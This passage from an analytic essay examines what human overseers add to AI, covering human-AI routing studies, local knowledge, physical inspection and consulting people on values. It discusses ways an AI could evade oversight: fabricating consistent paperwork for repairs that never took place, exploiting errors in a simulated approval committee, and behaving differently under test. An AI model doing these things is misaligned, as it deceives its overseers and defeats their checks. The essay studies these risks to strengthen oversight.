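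The people and models were closely matched, but routing still achieved little. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question source, confidence measure, and pairing of people with a model. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. The best overall result came from pairing Sonnet with unaided people, which got 68.0% of the held-out questions right, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. Nearly all of that net gain came from two sets of factual questions, one of them about local cultures.

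The three studies compare as follows:

| Model | AI alone | People alone | Best combination | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained to check facts | 87.7% | 80.6% | 91.3% | Not reported |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6, held-out questions | 67.0% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

The one clear success involved a single task, an AI built for that task, and a reliable confidence score. The two broader studies found many errors that people could have corrected, but very few were corrected.

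### Where people did better

The clearest human advantage in Shi and colleagues' study was in spotting danger. One test asks whether a household robot should carry out or refuse an instruction. On short, fully specified tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet would have followed, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people would have allowed. People were also more cautious with safe instructions, refusing 15 that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused only 1 that people correctly accepted. People's lead over Gemini on unsafe instructions was smaller, at 20 to 8.

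People were also right more often than Sonnet when the two disagreed about which of two nearly identical chatbot replies a user had preferred (42 times to 25). When they disagreed about pairs that differed more, Sonnet was right more often (75 times to 28). However, the raters did not see the earlier conversation, so an answer counted as wrong may have been reasonable given what they saw.

Of Xu and colleagues' fact-finding questions, people got 12 right that GPT-5-mini got wrong, and all 12 needed only one simple search. GPT-5-mini was better at questions that chained several facts together. Xu and colleagues also suspect that people are better at judging humour and at tedious puzzles that reward patience, but had few examples of either.

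People had no general advantage in detecting deception by AI. These are the accuracy figures from four tests, one of which appears in both studies:

| Test | Model | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | GPT-5-mini | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | GPT-5-mini | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | GPT-5-mini | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| SHADE-Arena | Sonnet 4.6 | about 61% | 68.9% |
| Liar's Bench | Sonnet 4.6 | 46.9% | 46.6% |

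People led on Hidden Agenda by only one conversation out of 60. On Liar's Bench, people and Sonnet both did worse than chance. But they failed on different questions, so a routing rule that always picked the correct answer when either gave one would have scored 61.5% on Liar's Bench and 84.9% on SHADE-Arena. Deception is therefore one of the areas where a good routing rule would help most.

### Why a person can add more than a second model

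In Shi and colleagues' study, people's errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other (0.60), which made people the more useful second opinion. Always choosing the better of the two models' answers would have got 74.9% of the held-out questions right. Always choosing the better of people's answers and one model's would have got 78.1% or 79.1% right, depending on the model. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sources, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall. Every source also contained questions that both models got wrong and people got right.

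Shi and colleagues did not test why the models' errors coincide more. A plausible explanation is that AI companies train their models on much of the same text using similar methods, so the models end up with similar gaps and tendencies. People learn from different experience, including handling objects like those the household robot was asked about.

A second check is worth much more when the two checkers miss different faults. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10% do, and the second check adds nothing. Asking the same model again is often close to this worst case. When Shi and colleagues asked a small open model SHADE-Arena questions five times each, it gave the same answer every time for 62% of them.

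The human answers in these studies may not have been fully independent of AI either. Xu and colleagues allowed participants to use AI tools to look things up, as long as they did not rely on them entirely. Most of Shi and colleagues' instructions did not mention outside help, and nobody knows how many raters consulted a chatbot. If many did, people working without AI would probably have made errors that overlapped less with the models' errors, though they might also have made more errors overall.

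### Help from AI spreads its errors

Showing people an AI's answer can reduce the independence that helps them catch its errors. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided people were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for people who saw Sonnet's suggested answers. The share of all questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%. The help based on splitting up questions had a similar effect, lowering accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%.

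Average accuracy does not show this damage. People scored 61.7% overall with Sonnet's suggestions, almost the same as their 62.5% without them, because the suggestions made them more accurate where Sonnet was right. An organisation that looked only at the average would conclude that the suggestions were harmless. If it tested the help that split up questions, it would see accuracy rise to 64.5% and might well adopt it. With either kind of help, its reviewers would be much less likely to correct the AI.

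In one example, AI help led raters to the wrong answer. A user had asked a chatbot whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and raters had to choose between two very similar replies, one of which ended by asking about a film the user had watched. The user had chosen that reply, and so did all three unaided raters. Sonnet's help described the film question as out of place and recommended the other reply, and all three raters who saw this help chose that one. Gemini's help broke the choice into smaller questions that led to the same wrong answer, and all three raters who saw it chose that answer too.

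Offering several answers did not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues showed raters three suggestions from Sonnet in random order, without its confidence in each. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong and another was right, raters who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% of the time on the test of user preferences. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. When the model was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

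It is uncertain how large the fall in Shi and colleagues' study was. They ran the aided and unaided conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random. The AI helper also could not search the web, although the models they compared people with could. On one set of factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26 points, so part of the fall came from poor help. But Jain and colleagues found the same over-reliance with an AI that did search the web, and paying people a bonus for accuracy did not reduce it.

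People can also trust AI too little, so simply telling them to trust it less would not be a good remedy. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were true, guided by verdicts from a simulated AI lie detector. The more confident the verdict, the further people departed from it, especially when it accused someone of lying. Their changes either reduced accuracy or made no difference. The researchers suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies and are reluctant to accuse anyone.

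Help is more promising when it gives people something to judge for themselves. The evidence-only help in Jain and colleagues' study did this, at least until the raters became more skilled. Shi and colleagues suggest testing it alongside a rule that people record their own answer first. Mitchell and colleagues also favour this rule, which would at least preserve the independent answer if the person later changed their mind.

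### Confidence does not show which cases need a person

One measure of how useful an AI's confidence is for routing is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For a useless score, this would be 50%. In Shi and colleagues' study, it was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence and 68% for Gemini's. It was 64% for the level of agreement among the three people, which the routing rules used as human confidence. On the deception questions in Xu and colleagues' study, it was close to 50% for every measure of GPT-5-mini's confidence.

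Adjusting the scores to match the AI's real accuracy does not fix this. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. But a model that gets 65% of its answers right and reports 65% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, and its scores don't help decide which answers to send to a person.

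Routing works worst when the AI is confidently wrong. On the unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where people were right. A rule that compared Sonnet's consistency with people's kept Sonnet's answer in all 39 cases. Another rule, fitted to Gemini's confidence, sent people only 54 of the 3,163 held-out questions. A third rule sent them none, so it missed all 418 errors that they could have corrected.

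An AI's inconsistent answers can also mean that a question is hard for everyone. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which Sonnet's five answers did not all agree. When people and Sonnet disagreed on questions about cultural knowledge, people were right more often, by 33 to 17. On logic and language puzzles, Sonnet was right more often, by 17 to 11, so sending these puzzles to people would have made the results worse.

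Shi and colleagues also tried routing questions by subject. They listed the kinds of question on which people had done well in Xu and colleagues' study, and had GPT-5.4-mini use the list to decide whether a person or the AI should answer each new question. This did about one point worse than the AI alone, a difference small enough to be chance. Patterns found in one set of tasks did not carry over to another. Methods that read a model's internal activity also did not consistently beat the better of the person and the AI.

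Overseers can sometimes combine two answers instead of choosing between them. If the household robot had refused an instruction whenever either Sonnet or the people objected, it would have avoided 48 more unsafe actions on the short tasks than with Sonnet alone, but it would also have refused 15 more safe ones. That may be a good trade if an unsafe action could burn down a house. The accuracy scores in these studies count a missed danger and a needless refusal equally, so they understate what a cautious human checker can add. But the person would have to check every case the AI approved, and there may be far too many.

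### How far the evidence goes

The human raters in all three studies were lay people from Prolific. Some of Xu and colleagues' questions require graduate-level science, and people answered only 12.5% of one such set correctly. Specialists would surely do better, and might catch errors that both lay people and the AI missed. Even lay raters can improve, and in Jain and colleagues' study their individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% during the research. These results are therefore a poor guide to what a security engineer could add when reviewing code.

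However, the 12.7% opportunity would probably be smaller across oversight work as a whole, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks partly for their difficulty to AI. They looked for tests on which a model scored below 70%, since a higher score would leave little for people to correct. They rejected one test of finding hidden flaws in code because a model already got 95.8% of it right, so people could have added at most 4.2 points.

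Mistakes in the answer keys could also make people look more useful than they are. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of the official answers to be correct, so up to 10% could be wrong, which is large compared with an opportunity of 12.7%. When the official answer is wrong and the AI is right, a person who makes the same mistake as the answer key appears to have corrected the AI. The researchers found one doubtful case in SHADE-Arena, where the official answer seems to record whether an agent's hidden task succeeded rather than whether the agent behaved suspiciously. This problem grows as AI improves, because wrong answer keys account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

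Xu and colleagues' study was too small to reliably detect the 0.4-point gain it reported. They estimate that if the true gain were that size, a study like theirs would find a statistically significant result only 5.4% of the time, barely more often than if there were no gain. The study therefore can't show whether combining people and GPT-5-mini works, but it does show that any gain from these methods was small compared with the 8.9 points available.

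Newer models have overtaken all of those in the three studies, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash were not their makers' strongest models at the time. The share of answers that people can correct cannot exceed the AI's error rate, so better models leave less for people to correct. None of the three studies paired experts with a leading model, so it is unknown whether expert reviewers would make up for this.

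### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would test the strongest models available and the people who would do the overseeing, such as security engineers checking an AI's changes to software. The AI and the engineers would need the same documents and tools, because otherwise a difference in access could look like a difference in skill. The cases should come from ordinary work rather than from tasks chosen because they are difficult for AI. Researchers could plant faults in some cases so that they knew the right answers, but they would also need some natural faults, since planted ones may be easier to find.

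The researchers would then assign cases at random to several arrangements:

- the best AI alone
- the best AI with a second AI that has had different training
- the best AI with an expert who works unaided
- the best AI with an expert who records a judgement and then sees evidence, but no verdict

The arrangement with two AIs is the most important one to compare with routing to people, but none of the three studies made that comparison. An organisation deciding whether to employ human checkers needs to know what they add beyond the AI checking it could buy for the same money. To find out, researchers would have to fix the routing rules in advance, using different tasks from those in the test, and count serious faults separately from trivial ones.

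The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose experts corrected the AI on 3% of cases and wrongly overruled it on 2%, for a net gain of one percentage point. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 4,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that gain, and more to compare several arrangements or look only at serious faults. Paying experts to judge so many cases would be expensive, which may be why researchers have used lay raters.

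A smaller first step would be to measure only what experts catch that a leading model misses, by having both judge the same few hundred cases separately. If the experts found almost nothing that the model had missed, no routing rule or form of help could make their skill useful on that task, and the larger experiment would be unnecessary. If they found several serious errors, researchers would next need to find a way to identify such cases in advance, or decide whether the errors were serious enough to justify having experts check every case.

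## Whether local knowledge and physical presence stay with people

Outside experiments, people and AI rarely work from the same information. A nurse or a site engineer knows things that no database contains. How long people keep this advantage depends on why the AI lacks the information. Someone may not have shared a file, no one may have recorded the information, or it may not exist until people make a decision.

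### The classic arguments

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the best-known defence of local knowledge, the economist Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning. He accepted that a well-chosen panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but thought they would still lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and a manager knows that a machine is standing idle.

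Hayek held that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, so the main task is to adapt quickly. A central office learns about circumstances through statistics, which group together things that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may decide what someone should do. The office therefore has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who needs surprisingly little information from outside. If tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and the people who use it economise without knowing why it is scarce.

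Much of this argument concerns the difficulty of collecting and processing information. In 1945 a central office could take in little more than tables of figures. An AI can read every manager's message and look at every photograph without averaging them first. In a column in Addis Fortune, the economist Daron Acemoglu cites Hayek's statement that dispersed knowledge cannot enter into statistics, and concludes that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it. That doesn't follow, since a language model can use information that was never turned into statistics.

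Acemoglu is more convincing when he reads Hayek as writing about the creation of information as much as its use. Hayek describes an economy that keeps running because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver. Nobody could have collected information about the second supplier's decision the day before, because the supplier had not yet made it.

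The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about tacit knowledge, such as that of a cyclist who can keep their balance but can't explain how. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that medical students can memorise the symptoms in a textbook and still be unable to diagnose anyone until they have practised at the bedside. There they learn percussion, for example, in which a doctor taps the patient's body and judges the result by touch and sound together.

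Polanyi showed something narrower than the claim people often credit to him, that machines can't acquire such knowledge. He accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, though never all of them. He also described how teachers convey what they can't put into words, by pointing to examples and relying on the student to work out the rest. Machines learn from examples too, as diagnostic systems have.

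A recording can hold knowledge that nobody can put into words, as one of Polanyi's stories illustrates. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated. He recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Fuchs probably could not have described what was distinctive about the walk, but the film captured it. Percussion is harder to replace, because there is no sound to record until someone taps, and the doctor decides where to tap next by how the last tap felt.

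James C. Scott, a political scientist, applied similar ideas to governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He used the Greek word *metis* for the practical know-how people gain from dealing with a particular place. In one of his examples, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easier to count and manage. The first planting grew well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had removed the variety that kept the soil healthy. Scott also discusses workers who protest by following every official rule exactly. This slows production badly because normal work depends on shortcuts and adjustments that the rules leave out.

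The forestry example again partly reflects cost, since a modern survey could track every tree. The protest is more worrying for anyone who wants AI to run things from manuals and official records. An AI trained on the rulebook might learn the procedure without the adjustments that make it work, and those adjustments may leave no record for it to learn from.

### Four kinds of local knowledge

Suppose that an AI system runs a village water scheme. It sets the pumping hours, orders repairs and writes the monthly report. A caretaker who lives in the village has the job of noticing when something is wrong, and knows several things that the AI does not:

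| Kind of knowledge | What the caretaker knows | How the AI could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Unshared records | An old repair book shows that the pump fails if it runs for more than ten hours | Someone scans the book |
| Unrecorded facts | The pump makes a grinding noise shortly before it jams | Someone fits a microphone, or the caretaker describes the noise |
| Confidences | A family has secretly tapped the main pipe | Villagers come to trust the AI, or it finds other evidence |
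| Choices still to come | The village has not yet settled how to share water in a drought, and will have to meet | The villagers decide |

Everyone would benefit if the AI had the caretaker's repair book and knew about the grinding noise. Hayek allowed for this when he wrote that people's special knowledge helps only if they make the decision or if someone else makes it with their "active coöperation". A caretaker who reports the noise is cooperating, and the report is useful even if the caretaker doesn't control the pump.

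### Records that the AI has not seen

Without context, people can do as badly as AI. Shi and colleagues asked people and AI models which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, without showing them the earlier conversation. People picked the preferred reply on 46.1% of the held-out questions, Gemini on 48.8% and Sonnet on 53.4%, while guessing would have got about half right. Nobody tested whether showing the conversation would have improved these results.

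Many workplace conversations also go unrecorded. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks in projects they knew well when they could use AI tools. The researchers thought one of several likely reasons was that the AI lacked undocumented knowledge of the projects. Those tools date from early 2025, and AI agents have since become far more capable. Claude takes the lead in about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, which suggests that missing context no longer rules out long tasks, at least in a company that can give its own AI the documents it needs.

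The evidence for a human advantage is mixed even on local customs, which seem like a better case for people. CulturalBench is a set of 1,227 questions about cultures around the world, each with four possible answers that a person or model must mark true or false. Shi and colleagues found that a single human rater got 60.2% of the questions right and a vote among three got 71.0%, while Gemini got 67.0% and Sonnet 72.8%. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answer and the three people's on each question would have scored 83.7%, so the people seem to have known a good deal that Sonnet did not.

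Much of that apparent knowledge is about the question format. All but 86 of the questions have exactly one true answer. Consider the questions that either the people or Sonnet, but not both, got right overall. When Sonnet marked several answers true, the people were right on 96 of these questions and Sonnet on 23. When Sonnet marked only one answer true, it was right on 133 and the people on 20. Gemini's results followed the same pattern. The people may have noticed that questions like these usually have one true answer, which has little to do with culture.

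The study also did not compare residents of a place with a model. The advantage did not hold against another model either. In a separate analysis by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini was about 7.5 percentage points more accurate on CulturalBench than the three-person vote.

A benchmark of this kind can only contain questions whose answers somebody has already written down, so it could not include a question about which family in the village is tapping the pipe. It therefore tests the local knowledge that AI is most likely to have.

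When people's advantage comes from records the AI hasn't seen, it usually ends when someone connects an account. Personal agents work better with access to their users' mail, calendars and files, so people grant it for convenience, without anyone deciding whether oversight depended on withholding it. If the water board connects its mailbox, the AI gets years of complaints, repair orders and arguments about who should pay. In an ordinary office, this advantage may last only months, and in many it has already ended. It will last longer where the records are on paper or privacy law restricts access. To check whether its reviewers rely on this advantage, an organisation can give the AI their records and see whether the reviewers still correct anything.

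The one reason to keep some records from an AI is that they could warn it of inspections. If it can read the caretaker's mail, for example, it can learn about a surprise visit planned for Tuesday. An honest system would not use this information, but oversight has to allow for dishonest ones. Little is lost by keeping the overseers' correspondence from the AI, but withholding the repair book would make the pump break more often.

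### Facts that nobody has written down

The grinding noise is harder to transfer than the repair book because somebody first has to realise that the noise matters. Even so, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI is changing Hayek's problem in two ways that move control towards the centre. AI can turn local know-how that used to be inseparable from a person into something an organisation can store, and it can process far more information than a head office once could.

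Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with this, though they also discuss conditions under which decentralisation could still prevail. Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, describes the result in their model as headquarters gaining access to local knowledge without needing anyone local to make decisions.

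People may slow this process by withholding what they know. The caretaker's knowledge of the pump gives the water board a reason to keep paying the caretaker. Once that knowledge is in the system, the board may decide it can manage without one. A caretaker who foresees this has a motive to keep unrecorded facts private. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise the longer-term worry that centralisation weakens people's incentive to invest in their own skills. If nobody local expects to decide anything, fewer people will bother to learn what the pump sounds like, and new local knowledge will stop forming.

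Another hopeful argument is that people learn from a few examples, while AI usually needs enormous numbers of them. The caretaker can learn within a week roughly when to believe a new repairman. Nobody has a large dataset about this one repairman, so an AI that learns from masses of data should be at a disadvantage.

Some experiments support this. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, people and language models watched someone play a game and predicted what the player would do next. The models were slightly better than people at predicting players who fitted a familiar type, such as a greedy person, but much worse when a player consistently did the opposite of what the type would suggest. Unlike the models, people also improved as they watched more rounds, and they expected a greedy player to be greedy in the next game too.

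The experiments used older, less capable models, so they don't establish how today's best models would do. Even without better models, an AI can make up for slow learning if it has more to learn from. A caretaker might hear a particular pump fault once in ten years, while an AI that runs 500 pumps would encounter it about 50 times a year. Learning from few examples is most useful when few exist, as with a new colleague or in the first days of an emergency. A fair test would start a person and an AI at a new site on the same day, with the same access, and compare their predictions after a week and again after several months.

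The human advantage in knowing unrecorded facts in general will probably shrink over years, as sensors get cheaper and people talk to AI systems more at work. It is unlikely to disappear completely while circumstances keep changing. For example, the village may install a microphone to monitor the pump, but the next problem may be goats at the storage tank, which the microphone would not detect.

The water board could track this by logging every correction the caretaker makes and noting why the AI lacked the information. If the same kind of correction recurs, the board should add a sensor or a new question to the caretaker. The advantage has ended if the caretaker stops making kinds of corrections that nobody had thought of, and still makes none after a drought or a replacement of equipment, rather than just during a quiet month.

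### What people tell only those they trust

In *What's left for humans?*, the AI researcher Wei expects private knowledge to be one of the few lasting human advantages. His examples are romantic matchmaking, venture capital and expensive houses that the owners never advertise. He thinks AI will gain access to some of this knowledge, but sees no way for it to outcompete humans where people guard critical information within their own circles.

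Hayek also used an estate agent as an example of someone who lives by local knowledge. Property websites have since published much of what an ordinary agent used to know, so Wei has to go to the top of the market to find sellers who keep quiet. Those sellers keep quiet by choice, so the advantage depends on their willingness to confide in one party and not another, and very little on the AI's intelligence.

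Villagers might tell the caretaker about the illegal connection because the caretaker is a neighbour and will handle it tactfully, but they may fear that anything they tell the AI will reach the water board by evening. Such information is especially valuable for oversight because it often concerns things that someone is trying to keep out of the records. If the AI's report shows no losses from the main pipe, perhaps only someone the villagers trust will learn why the taps run dry.

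But people may not always prefer to confide in other people. Many already tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a neighbour, who might gossip. Secrets also leave traces that an AI could find. A personal agent that reads a family's messages may find the plumber's receipt, and a flow meter may show water disappearing at night. This advantage could therefore last for decades in some communities and only a few years in others. It would end if people became as willing to confide in an AI as in a person, or if the AI could work out the secret without them.

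This is hard to test because researchers can't count secrets that people are still keeping. They could wait until a hidden problem becomes public, then check who knew about it and whether the AI had already reported it. A water board could do this for every theft or case of corruption across its villages. If the AI had usually raised the problem first, the people the caretakers confide in would no longer be adding much.

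Oversight that relies on confidences also has weaknesses. Nobody else can easily verify what the caretaker has heard, and the caretaker may say nothing if the family with the illegal connection are cousins. A second person in the village whom people could tell would help, as would checking the pipe for illegal connections.

### What people find out only by choosing

Unlike the other things the AI doesn't know, how the village will share water in a drought may not be decided yet. The economist James Buchanan argued in a 1982 essay (Liberty Fund publishes an extract) that people work out what they want in the course of choosing, rather than bringing a complete set of preferences to the market. He concluded that even an "idealized omniscient designer" could not duplicate the result of voluntary exchange, because the participants don't know beforehand what they will choose.

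An AI could survey every household and propose a rota. A farmer who had said in the survey that two dry days a week were unacceptable might then hear at the village meeting that a neighbour has a newborn baby, and offer to accept three. No record of the farmer's views from the day before would contain that offer, because it arose at the meeting.

Buchanan's claim is very strong, and the evidence for it can't be decisive. An AI that had watched hundreds of such meetings might predict the rota well, as an experienced local politician might. A water board could test this by recording the AI's prediction before each meeting and comparing it with the village's decision. Consistently accurate predictions would show that the outcome was foreseeable. They wouldn't settle whether the prediction could replace the meeting, because that depends on what people are entitled to decide about their own lives.

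This kind of knowledge lasts as long as people keep making the choices. The villagers could lose it without any improvement in AI if they found the AI's rota tolerable and stopped holding meetings. They would then no longer learn what they were willing to give up for one another, and the AI would be relying on increasingly old information about their preferences.

### What being on site adds

Physical presence gives an overseer information that has not passed through the AI under review. Suppose the AI reports that a contractor replaced a valve in May. An auditor may find that the work order, invoice and payment record all match the claim, because the AI wrote all three. A caretaker can look at the valve and see whether it is new.

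The caretaker's skill matters much less here than in checking the AI's reasoning. Suppose 10 of 100 repairs never took place and the AI has produced consistent paperwork for all 100. A mediocre inspector who visits every site and recognises an old part half the time should find about 5 of the missing repairs, while even the best auditor will find none by reading the paperwork.

Polanyi's discussion of tools helps to explain when an instrument can substitute for physical presence. A blind person using a stick stops noticing the jerks against their palm and begins to feel the kerb at the far end, because the stick transmits each contact to the hand. A dashboard can work in the same way if it shows readings straight from the meter. If the AI selects or summarises the readings, it can influence what the overseer perceives.

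A person who is present can also make checks that nobody planned. The caretaker can turn the tap, smell the water, or ask the woman at the well why she is queuing so early, and then use what they learn to decide what to ask next. A fixed camera shows only what its installer thought worth watching. The woman may also be franker with a neighbour than on a form.

Shi and colleagues found that people were right 84.7% of the time on held-out questions about household robots, compared with 83.6% for Gemini and 78.3% for Sonnet. The raters read the same written instructions as the models, so their lead, which was only about a point over Gemini, came from skill rather than from being present.

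AI help also weakened this advantage. On detailed unsafe instructions, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% when Gemini split up the question. A few of the official answers are debatable. In one, the robot refuses an instruction to slice a potato without guidance, which many people would consider harmless.

### Robots and sensors

Some parts of a site visit are much easier to automate than others. A cheap camera can watch the storage tank, and a flow meter can measure a leak better than any caretaker. People lose their advantage in routine observation once someone installs these devices, which requires no advance in robotics.

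A machine that is on the spot and has good sensors may already see more than the person beside it. Wei's self-driving Tesla could see in every direction at once. He describes taking over from it a few times because he thought it was entering the wrong lane, then finding that the car had been right. This is one driver's experience, but it is a reason not to assume that people know best because they are physically present.

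Handling objects is harder for AI. Wei points out that most physical tasks are designed for hands with fingers and opposable thumbs, which engineers have found difficult to build. He regards this as a temporary gap, like the trouble AI had with clicking and dragging on web pages. Agents now use websites routinely, which supports his view, though physical mistakes, such as mishandling a valve, can do more damage than a missed click.

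Robots have started to work for long stretches outside the laboratory. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These runs are impressive, but each repeated one familiar job. Someone inspecting a water scheme has to handle a series of different problems, such as opening a rusted gate, finding a buried valve and deciding what to do when the cover will not come off.

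A robot's success rate on single actions can also overstate how often it would complete such a visit. Suppose an inspection takes 20 separate actions and any failure ends it. A robot that succeeds at each action 95% of the time will complete only 36% of its visits. At 99% it will complete 82%, and it needs about 99.9% to complete 98%. Robots that can recover from mistakes will do better. The useful measurement is therefore the share of whole visits a robot completes without human intervention at sites it has never seen.

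Even a perfectly dexterous robot could replace the caretaker as a check on the AI only if it were independent of that AI. If the AI that runs the water scheme also controls the robot, or summarizes what the robot saw, the robot's visit adds one more record from the same source. Someone or something other than that AI would have to control the robot, its pictures would have to reach the overseer unaltered, and somebody would have to make sure that it had gone to the right village. For now, sending a person with a phone is often the simplest way to meet these conditions, provided that the person's instructions and report do not pass through the AI either.

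This suggests that people will keep some advantages of physical presence longer than others. Machines already watch known locations wherever someone has paid for them. People will probably keep their lead in improvised physical work at untidy sites for some years, but robots are improving, so that lead may not last for decades. People could keep their advantage in independent checking for longer, because replacing them would require trustworthy ways to control the machines as well as capable machines.

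A water board could test all three by planting physical faults that do not show up in any record, such as a loosened fitting, an old part in a new box, or a photograph of a full tank taped in front of the camera. It would compare what the AI finds from its sensors, what a separately controlled robot finds, and what a caretaker finds on an ordinary visit. If the robot caught everything the caretaker caught, at sites neither had seen before, the board would no longer need the caretaker for physical inspections. Villagers might still tell the caretaker things they would not tell the robot.

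## Whether people must be asked what they value

An AI that serves people has to get its goals from them, so values look like the human advantage that better AI is least likely to end. But this argument often combines three separate claims:

- People are the *source* of human values.
- People *know* those values better than an AI could.
- Someone must actually *consult* people before an AI acts on their values.

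Whose preferences count is a separate question from who can best predict them. For example, only a diner's own taste makes a dish the right one for her, but her husband may be better at guessing which dish she will enjoy. The waiter still asks her. Smith's argument that people will keep an edge depends on their knowing what they want better than AI does, which could stop being true if AI became very good at predicting people. Anyone who still wanted to consult people would then need another reason.

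### The committee that need not meet

Sophie Bridgers, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind the fact-checking study, argued about this with a commenter called Charlie on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Charlie was responding to a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who describe people as by definition more accurate than AI about human values. He objected that people's answers do not give direct access to an underlying truth. People answer differently in different contexts, and sometimes reject their own answers when asked about them.

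Bridgers replied that she meant a value is a human value only if people hold it, and an action fits human values only if people would endorse it under good conditions. She did not mean that people always describe or apply their values well, since someone who is rushed or poorly informed can get both wrong. She suggested it would be better to say that people are by definition the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to obtain. To obtain it, she would use expert judgement, deliberation among people from different cultures, and AI help in spotting contradictions.

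Charlie accepted that people are the source of information about human values, but he thought trying to make them more accurate was doomed, because their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone framed the argument. Some people may also regard their snap judgements as an important part of being human. He would prefer an AI to learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement.

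Charlie's strongest point was that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, and a capable AI can predict physical systems. Before an important decision, the AI could predict what the committee would say and treat the prediction as the committee's feedback. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet. Charlie added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than one that exists only in the AI's reasoning.

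Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. She thought people would have to provide some input to check them. She agreed that people could do less if the check went well, though they would still need to check again from time to time because values change and AI systems drift. She was thinking mainly of training, testing and monitoring AI, and did not expect people to approve every decision it made in use.

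Charlie's argument depends on the prediction being accurate, and Bridgers accepts that accurate predictions would reduce the need for people. By the end, they disagreed only about how hard it would be to establish that accuracy.

### What the prediction would have to get right

A committee might approve a proposal on Tuesday and reject it on Thursday, so no AI could predict its decisions correctly every time. A fair standard for the AI is how often a second committee, with similar members and the same evidence, would agree with the first. An AI that met this standard would be as good a guide to the committee's decisions as convening another committee.

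Checking this requires some real meetings. Suppose an AI predicts the committee's verdict on 10,000 proposals a year, and overseers choose 300 of them at random for the committee to decide. If the AI is right all 300 times, the overseers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. That would spare the committee 9,700 meetings, a large gain for Charlie's side. But up to 100 verdicts a year could still be wrong, and the overseers would not know which.

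The wrong verdicts could be concentrated in new situations. A random sample consists mostly of routine proposals, so it reveals little about how the AI would do on the first proposal of its kind. If Buchanan was right that people work out what they want as they choose, the committee may have no view on such a proposal until its members have argued about it.

An AI that needs predicted approval also has a reason to search for proposals that get it. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans that a real committee would reject, and it wrongly predicts approval for 1% of them. If those ten plans serve its goal better than the acceptable plans do, it will choose one of them. Its predictions can therefore be accurate for plans in general but wrong for the plans it selects. Charlie is right that nobody can flatter or bribe a simulated committee, but an AI could exploit the simulation's mistakes without anyone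 outside noticing.

For the same reason, it matters who does the checking. If the AI makes the predictions, picks the test cases and reports the results, its overseers learn only what it chooses to tell them. Bridgers worried that a system which understood people perfectly might use that understanding to deceive them, for instance by behaving differently in testing than in use. The overseers would need to choose the cases themselves and have each prediction on record before the committee met.

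### What asking is worth to an AI

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically when an AI has reason to let a person stop it. In their model, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

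Suppose an action is worth +10 if the person would like it and −20 if not, and the robot thinks there is a 70% chance they would. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. A person who knows what they want would allow the good action and block the bad one, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, which is 6 more than acting at once.

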